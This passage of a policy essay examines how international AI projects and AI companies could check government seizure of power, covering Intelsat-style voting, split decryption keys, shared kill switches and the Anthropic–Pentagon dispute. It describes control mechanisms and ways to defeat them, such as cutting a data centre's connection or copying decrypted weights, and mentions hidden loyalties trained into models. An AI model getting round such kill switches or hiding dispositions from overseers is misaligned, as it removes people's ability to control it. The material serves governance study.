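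Members of Amodei's coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs, which makes it easier to join but gives them little power over one another. If an American president used AI to seize power, the allies could protest, cut off supplies, or expel the United States, which provides most of the coalition's strength. They could not vote on what American AI systems do or switch them off. Amodei relies on each country's domestic safeguards to prevent such a seizure, so his coalition mainly balances against outsiders.

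### Intelsat, the model for a shared project

MacAskill's plan would give allies some control over the AI itself. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built the network alone. It chose to share the project because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

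Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to work with other nations on the network. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

Each country's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

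The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and removed COMSAT as manager of the system. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after cables and regional satellites had taken much of its business and the Cold War had ended.

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share a strategically valuable technology and later accept less control over it. However, armed forces had their own satellites, so Intelsat never controlled anything that could win a war. Everyone also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If the United States expected its lead in AI to grow, it would have less reason to promise allies better terms later.

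The AGI version would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to making advanced chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to chip-making, in the hope that this will make China more willing to join later.

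Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Several governments would control this centralised project, and its protection against tyranny depends on how they divide that control.

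### Counting the votes

Each member's vote depends on its equity, or ownership share, in the project. Countries are "in good standing" if they neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members.

| Holder | Equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries can, companies and individuals cannot |

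Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States could make these alone, and the others could pass nothing without it. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block one. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what constraints to put on its model spec, the document that states how it should behave and that developers use in training it.

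The nine founders together have 67% of the equity, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds needed to pass a measure. If everyone else voted against a measure, almost any founder could defeat it by changing sides, but the United States could usually seek votes from other members instead. It needs 14.7 points on top of its own 52, or about 31% of the others' combined share. At Intelsat it needed 12.5 of the others' 39.9 points, also about 31%. By vote share alone, the allies would have about as much influence as they had at Intelsat in 1964.

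They could lose that influence if companies invested heavily. If companies bought the whole 23% and could not vote, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 68% of the vote. It would then have two-thirds by itself, and only the count of founders would restrain it. It would reach exactly two-thirds (52/78) once 22 points of equity carried no vote.

The draft treaty may make it easier than it looks for the United States to reach two-thirds of the votes. The treaty is unclear on whether countries in good standing can vote their 10% of the equity. It makes vote share proportional to equity, which suggests they can, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and the plan reserves seats on the governing board for countries that have contributed more than 1% of the investment. If the 10% carries no vote, companies would need to buy only 12 points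 for the United States to reach two-thirds. The later investors would also buy their equity in stages, and before they bought any, the United States could have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%.

The count of founders is therefore essential, but the draft treaty omits it. Under the draft, two-thirds of the vote share is enough for any major decision, including amending the treaty. If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could rewrite the rules alone and cancel the promise to renegotiate them. MacAskill warns that many of his specifics are probably wrong, so the omission may be an oversight, but a real treaty would need to correct it.

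Requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity, would be a poor correction because a few small holders could block any decision. If companies held 23% without a vote, for example, at most 77% could be cast in favor. Restoring the count of founders or capping the American vote, as Intelsat eventually did, would be simpler.

China's participation would raise a similar problem. If China bought the whole 23%, it would outvote the eight smaller founders. China and the United States would then together have 75%, enough to amend the draft treaty against the wishes of every other member.

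Forethought argues for fixed, weighted votes over simpler systems. If votes were proportional to population, a country could gain power by adding citizens, perhaps including digital ones. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But Forethought concedes that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary.

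The draft treaty requires permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Waiting for AGI would let negotiators use it to help design better institutions. But by then the United States might no longer need its allies' chips, money or researchers, so the allies would be wise to settle the minimum terms beforehand.

### Splitting the key

A vote constrains a country only if the country cannot go ahead after losing it. MacAskill therefore proposes encrypting the model weights, if technically feasible, so that decrypting them requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing.

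Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read them. Shamir's method splits the key into shares. Suppose three governments want any two of them to be able to recover the key, which is 7. A computer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, for example

y = 7 + 4x.

It gives each government one point on the line: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two governments can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One government alone learns nothing about where the line crosses, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

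A threshold of six uses a curve in place of the line:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Here s is the key, and the computer picks the other five coefficients at random. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but with only five points, some curve fits for every possible value of s. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five shares do not make some keys likelier than others.

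If each founder held one share, four governments could block decryption by withholding theirs. If four lost their shares, nobody could ever recover the weights without a backup. The United States would have no veto of its own, since six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without it. To regain one, it could ask for four shares while the others kept one each, with a threshold of nine out of twelve. It would still need five partners to decrypt the weights, but the other eight would be one share short without it.

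Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machines might then copy them. Developers also have the weights during training, before anyone has split a key. Some chips can keep decrypted data hidden even from the machine's owner, but a government that physically held the chips and had AGI to help it would be a formidable attacker. Secret sharing is therefore most useful for models that members store and rarely use, and least useful for a commercial system that runs all day.

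### Shared kill switches

Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, so they could respond if the United States tried to take full control after the project created AGI.

Forethought does not specify how many leaders would have to agree to a shutdown. If any one of them could order it, a hacker would need to deceive only one government. If each of the nine founders independently had a 1% chance per year of causing a false or malicious shutdown, the project would have an 8.6% chance per year of at least one. If six had to agree, such shutdowns would be much rarer, but the United States could prevent any shutdown by winning over three of the other eight founders.

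Soldiers who occupied a data centre could defeat a switch that relies on a "stop" signal by cutting the centre's connection to the outside world. Chips that stopped working unless enough founders regularly renewed their permission would be harder to capture, because cutting the connection would shut them down. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, which favours private companies with shareholders all over the world, includes the related idea that a set number of parties acting together could remotely disable critical AI hardware.

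MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. As a milder alternative, each founding state could own some of the chips, with the power to destroy them if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This would deny an aggressor the allies' chips but leave the American half running.

### An American-led partnership and one without America

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership that would give allies less formal power. His model is the F-35 fighter development programme, in which American allies paid part of the cost and received access and contracts according to their contribution. He considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by funding, but thinks each could lead to deadlock or let allies outvote the United States. He expects the American government to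 make the decisions after consulting its allies and the companies involved.

The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Belfield considers spreading them across countries but worries that this would raise costs, weaken security and make it harder to prove that nobody is conducting a secret training run. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed.

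The allies' power would come from their ability to complain and to leave. Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most of them more or less satisfied, and that having to explain its plans to them would make reckless decisions less likely. Rivals would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because it would be hard to prepare one secretly with so many partners. He ranks an allied partnership above both a private project and a purely American one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, but second to the American project for security and last for feasibility.

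These rankings are his own judgement, and the one for misuse depends heavily on timing. An ally can threaten to leave while the project still needs its money, chips or staff. Once the project has built AGI, an ally that left would lose its access and might do the United States very little harm. Britain's experience of the Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb is a warning of this risk.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" without the United States or China. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing infrastructure, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They now have to choose between using American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers can restrict access or take their data, and avoiding it, which may leave them behind economically and militarily.

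The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. These would multiply Europe's capacity, but American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

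Abecassis and colleagues do not think the bridge powers need to match this spending. They project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and a leading training run nearly $7 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But a frontier laboratory needs many experiments and repeated training runs, and they admit that keeping up would probably require much more investment.

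The plan also depends on American chips, which the US government could withhold if it saw the partnership as a competitor. The plan's main attraction is that it could create another independent centre of AI power that no American president could seize by occupying a data centre in Virginia. Even if the partnership were slightly behind the frontier, it might help its members defend themselves and bargain, provided the small lag did not become a decisive disadvantage.

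| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Where the compute is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | The United States and other democracies, then others that meet its standards | Each country for itself | Not specified |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other investors | The United States on most matters; it needs five other founders for major decisions | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
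| Belfield's partnership | The United States and its democratic allies | The United States, after consultation | The United States |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | Appointed managers overseen by member states | A few shared sites, mainly in member countries |

### What allies can bargain with now

The allies' strongest asset is their role in the chip supply chain. Forethought noted in March 2025 that the United States depended on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan for irreplaceable parts of the chain. Allies could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to sell them to China.

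Threatening to sell to China would be powerful because the American lead depends on China's shortage of chips. Anthropic credits export controls with limiting China's supply. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. A few allied governments could narrow that gap by changing their export rules.

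However, carrying out the threat would be dangerous for the allies. Belfield points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace its protection. Withholding new chips also wouldn't affect those already installed in American data centres. The allies' leverage would shrink if the United States built its own supply chain or acquired enough chips to develop AGI, so they have more to gain from bargaining early.

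Forethought thinks modest threats from allies might be enough to persuade the United States to share control, since its plan leaves the United States with most of that control. The United States would also split the costs with its allies and gain foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. American leaders would care most about sharing costs if they expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. If they expected a sudden leap to superintelligence, they would make larger concessions to secure the project, and frightened allies might make more extreme threats. But American leaders would also expect to gain more by going alone, so it is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

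Allies can also restrict access to their markets. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives European officials some influence over American companies that want European customers, but much less over the American government, because the Act does not apply to systems that states use only for military or national security purposes.

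*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the British government's plan for a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Under the compact, people would keep control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

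The compact would not give any country a say in how another uses its AI, but its rules on openness could help allies notice a dangerous lead or a secret project in time to respond. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law. Waiting may make the talks easier, but it leaves Britain without a legal power over AI companies that it could use as leverage in the talks.

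### If the host seizes the project

An American president who wanted sole control of a shared project could send troops to its American data centres. Treaties would not physically stop them. The troops would capture all the compute under Belfield's plan and half under MacAskill's.

Kill switches and split keys are meant to make it pointless for a US president to seize a joint AI project. These safeguards would fail if the president's engineers had already copied the decrypted weights, because the engineers could run the copy on ordinary American chips that have no shared kill switch. The United States has so much compute outside any joint project that keeping the weights secret matters more than being able to disable the project's machines.

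*Open global investment* suggests that allies could respond by seizing the data centres on their own territory. This would help only if they could run the data centres without American staff or permission. With equal key shares, six of the eight remaining founders could decrypt the weights and run the AGI themselves. The president would then face a coalition with the same AI and half the project's compute, which is much closer to a balance of power than if the allies held machines they could not use. Weighted shares that preserve an American veto would remove this option, so allies have a strong reason to insist on equal shares and the United States has a clear reason to refuse.

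The draft treaty also proposes that the model spec prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. An AI trained this way might refuse to help someone seize power. Someone with the weights and enough time could retrain it, so this refusal would be most useful for delaying the president while the allies acted.

### Delay and leaks

International organisations are often slow, and *Open global investment* notes that none of them runs a frontier AI project. MacAskill himself worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent decisions about safety. The F-35 programme that Belfield uses as his model is notorious for delays and rising costs.

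A small membership would help allies reach agreement. Intelsat's founders needed only two years to agree on interim terms, partly because the United States kept the United Nations out of the talks and the Europeans negotiated as a bloc. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could make everyday decisions on its own. The allies would have a say mainly on major decisions, where some delay may be useful. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause development for even a few months could be hugely valuable. Still, Intelsat's 60-day deadline for breaking a deadlock would be far too long during a cyberattack, so the founders of an AI project would have to agree on emergency rules in advance.

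Leaks are a more serious drawback, because any member can leak a technical secret that all of them know. If each of nine governments had a 5% chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%. Split keys are much safer, because a thief would need six shares. At the same rate, the chance of losing that many in a year is about one in 870,000. So the project could share control widely while letting far fewer people see its research.

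Belfield acknowledges that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. But several of the other spies were Americans. Belfield also notes that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level of a widely used five-level security scale, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A project guarded by the Five Eyes governments might well leak less than those companies.

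### The countries left outside

A coalition could divide power among its members and still dominate everyone else. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan. An AI-designed biological weapon would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Inspectors need access to rival countries as well as friendly ones, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

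Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verification, with the most vulnerable countries playing a central role in setting standards. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that inspections can be very hard to agree on. In 2001, after about a decade of work, the United States abandoned negotiations over a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks this difficulty is a reason to start early. It also supports Forethought's view that a small coalition is more feasible, at least at first.

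Forethought proposes giving countries outside the project reasons to cooperate. Those in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1% of the total equity.

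These benefits give outsiders a reason not to steal the weights, race ahead unsafely or attack, but no way to enforce the promise about sovereignty. If the coalition gained a decisive lead, a country in good standing would be like Pettit's slave with a kindly master, and its standing would depend on a vote it might have no part in. Forethought wants the reassurances to be credible but is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. One possible compromise is to give some outside countries shares in the kill switch but not in the decryption key. They could then help stop the coalition's AI if it threatened them, but could not run it themselves.

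MacAskill has also become less sure that the world needs such a project. In a note to the newsletter version, Forethought says he now puts more weight on the possibilities that AI progress will accelerate more slowly and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for giving one project a monopoly, even one run by nine governments.

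## Independent AI companies as a check on government

MacAskill's plan would turn AI companies into contractors for one project run by governments. Another proposal would keep the companies separate from the state and competing with one another, so governments would have to get frontier AI from people who can refuse to provide it. The state, competitors and the public would also need to check the companies' power.

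### Buterin's three forces

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the general case for dividing power in his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025). He starts from people's fear of big government, big business and the mob, meaning a public united behind a single cause or leader. But he argues that progress depends on governments, businesses and an active public. He therefore proposes keeping each force limited by the other two and divided within itself, with companies competing, public bodies constraining one another, and civil society made up of many institutions with different aims.

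Buterin thinks this balance used to maintain itself fairly well. Large organisations were clumsy because coordinating many people is hard, and their ideas leaked out when employees changed jobs or rivals took their products apart. Automation reduces the coordination problem, since a company can now grow without hiring. Proprietary technology makes ideas less likely to leak. Customers can use a closed AI model over the internet but cannot inspect it, change it or run it themselves, so use of the technology spreads much faster than control over it.

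A hypothetical example shows how much leakage matters. Suppose one company is twice the size of another and grows by 50% a year while the smaller one grows by 40%. After ten years, the larger company will be four times the size of the smaller one. If imitation also erased 15% of its lead each year, it would be only about 1.8 times as large, so imitation can stop a lead from growing even if the smaller company never fully catches up.

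Buterin therefore wants governments to mandate diffusion. His examples include the European Union's requirement that devices use a common charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and software licences that require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its code. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, and he favours tools that work with a company's product whether or not the company agrees.

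The danger of diffusion is that terrorists and criminals get AI too. Buterin's response is d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, a programme he introduced in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It aims to make defensive technologies advance faster than offensive ones. For example, wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air would make an engineered pandemic easier to stop, and software with mathematical proofs of its security would be harder to hack. Better defences would reduce the harm people can do with widely available AI models.

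The programme depends on defences being ready in time, but fitting air filters in a country's schools and offices takes years, while a company can release a model's weights in an afternoon. Buterin accepted in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that the defences might not be ready, and proposed a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover all chips or none, so these bodies could not keep one user's chips running while stopping everyone else's.

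Mandated diffusion also conflicts with using companies as a check. If the weights of the best models were public, a government could run them itself, and no supplier could refuse it access or hold it to any terms. Diffusion would still help the public and smaller countries resist a government with powerful AI.

### AI systems as a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) extend checks and balances to AI itself. They argue that lawmakers keep treating AI as something familiar, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and so regulate it through overlapping and contradictory rules. They propose treating some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, the "Digital Gorilla", alongside people, the state and enterprises. They map how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power flows among the four, and propose a federal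 arrangement in which each actor checks the others.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that AI already screens job applicants, decides on loans and trades on financial markets with little human involvement. Their claim is about what these systems do, and they don't argue that AI is conscious or should count as a person. They add that much regulation applies only once a system is in use, after its designers have made the choices that matter most. That is a good reason to examine how companies train their models as well as what customers do with them.

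It is less clear that an AI system can be a separate counterweight. If a model does whatever its owner wants, it adds to the owner's power. If its developer trains it to refuse certain orders from anyone, the refusal may restrain a government, but the developer chose which orders the model would refuse. The model would be independent of both only if neither could retrain it, and such a model would itself need strong checks. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, which leaves out the states where the other three actors are already least balanced.

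### How a contract could restrain a government

A company that supplies AI to a government can write limits into the contract. Forethought recommends that these contracts, and the AI systems' model specs, include rules against helping with a coup. In April 2025, Forethought listed "technically enforced terms of service" as a safeguard that a leader cannot remove unilaterally.

Technical enforcement matters a great deal because a written limit only lets the company complain, sue or end the contract, provided it learns of the breach. A technical limit works even if no one notices the attempted breach. The company can train the model to refuse forbidden uses, or attach a monitor that detects and blocks them.

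Anthropic uses training, monitoring and a usage policy to limit its commercial model, Claude. But Claude Gov, the version it built for national security customers, had much weaker enforcement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its monitor gave prompts a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company could not technically enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so the limits in the dispute that followed were promises by the customer.

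### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for these customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

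That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

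Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

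The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal decision followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, had just called the company an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" on the draft contract.

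Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. The appeals court weighed one company's limited financial loss against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

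Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism of the government, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. But she rejected the company's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

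The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform authorised tasks, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The two courts applied laws with different definitions, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

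| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
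| Result | Struck down the designation, the ban across government and the ban on contractors' dealings | Left the Pentagon free to remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law targeted deception and subversion, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated ...".

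On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The designation remains in effect while the request is pending. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

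### Whether the terms held

Forethought's claim held literally, in that the Pentagon never altered Anthropic's terms without its consent. Instead, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier and tried to make refusal expensive enough to deter others. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it.

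The stronger version of the claim, about technical enforcement, remains untested because Anthropic had none. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance would keep refusing after the contract ended, for as long as the Pentagon used it, which could delay a government that depended on it. But under the appeals court's reading, technical enforcement would also make the supplier easier to exclude, because building in a refusal means designing the product not to perform some function. The court held that good intentions are no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Unless the full court narrows that reading, more effective limits give the government a stronger legal case for removing the company that sets them.

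Competition also weakens a company's power to refuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. A government buying AI needs only one willing seller, whereas a threshold rule requires several key-holders to agree. If each of five capable companies independently had an 80% chance of refusing some use, the chance that all five would refuse is only 33%. Having several competing developers protects against a takeover by any one of them, which is a major argument against a single project, but it makes it harder for any one of them to restrain the state.

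A company has more leverage when it has something its rivals lack. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. Only weeks earlier, the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though Lin's injunction had suspended that order by then. Anthropic's temporary lead in capability may have strengthened its position more than its contract did.

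### A supplier's influence as a security risk

The government's case deserves serious consideration, apart from how it treated Anthropic. A commander who relies on an AI system needs to know it will work in battle, and the company that trains it decides what it will refuse. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down during important operations.

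Michael's memorandum also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael also recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If his recollection is accurate, the arrangement would have put a private company uncomfortably close to the chain of command.

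Anthropic answered that it has no access to a model after delivering it, so it cannot shut down Claude Gov or see the prompts. It also said that Claude Gov does not change by itself and that the Pentagon tests every new version before approving it. Lin found no evidence to the contrary, and the government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". If the Pentagon kept using a version it had already tested, its AI would become outdated.

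That reply is correct, but it applies to every supplier, and it describes the same power that makes secret loyalties dangerous. OpenAI also trains its own new models and could hide a disposition in them. The Pentagon can point out that Anthropic had refused to permit all lawful uses, which is a reason to expect refusals from its models. But an openly stated limit is easier to test for than a hidden one, and punishing a company for insisting on limits gives others a reason to keep quiet about what they have trained into their models. Independent testing and using several suppliers would reduce the risk from all of them.

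In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends a narrower position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that courts may review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI staying in the contract while reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

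Officials have also objected on democratic grounds. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority does not belong to a tech company. Voters cannot dismiss a company's chief executive, and the limits he sets may not be as widely acceptable as a ban on mass surveillance; another company might, for example, refuse to support the defence of an ally.

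Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company's refusal to sell leaves the decision with the government as long as the government can buy elsewhere. If it can't, the refusal becomes a veto, and the democratic objection is strongest. It is therefore hard for a company to be both an effective and a legitimate check through refusal alone.

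Companies may be more useful for raising the alarm. Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demands public, brought the government's reasons before two courts and drew in people with no contract at stake. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, and 149 former judges also filed in support. None of them could stop the Pentagon, but Congress could write the two limits into law, which would make elected representatives responsible for them.

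An attempted coup would differ from this dispute because it would be illegal, so even a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would not entitle a president to the supplier's help. But the Pentagon initially decides what is lawful, and a supplier that cannot see how its model is used would not know when to object.

### Who checks the companies

A company that can restrain a president could also be the source of the danger, since two of Forethought's scenarios begin with a CEO. Forethought wants security inside AI companies strong enough to keep even senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without guardrails. Someone independent of the executives has to confirm that the security is that strong.

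Boards have the formal power to do this but may be unable to enforce their decisions, as OpenAI's non-profit board found in November 2023. After it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Staff can overrule a board in this way, but the threat to leave would not work against a company that had automated their work.

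*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a trust that Anthropic created to protect its board from investors. Trustees with no financial stake in the company gain the power to choose most of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Most of the trust's power, like that of OpenAI's old board, is only formal until a serious conflict tests it.

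Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given access similar to that of its own employees to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

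Anthropic's evaluators have less power than the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, to whom the company compares them. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR can find a problem and publish it, which is valuable because a hidden loyalty depends on secrecy, but it cannot stop a training run or a release. Working in both companies lets METR compare them, but its blind spots could affect the scrutiny of both. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry and required companies to answer their findings would make this check much less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

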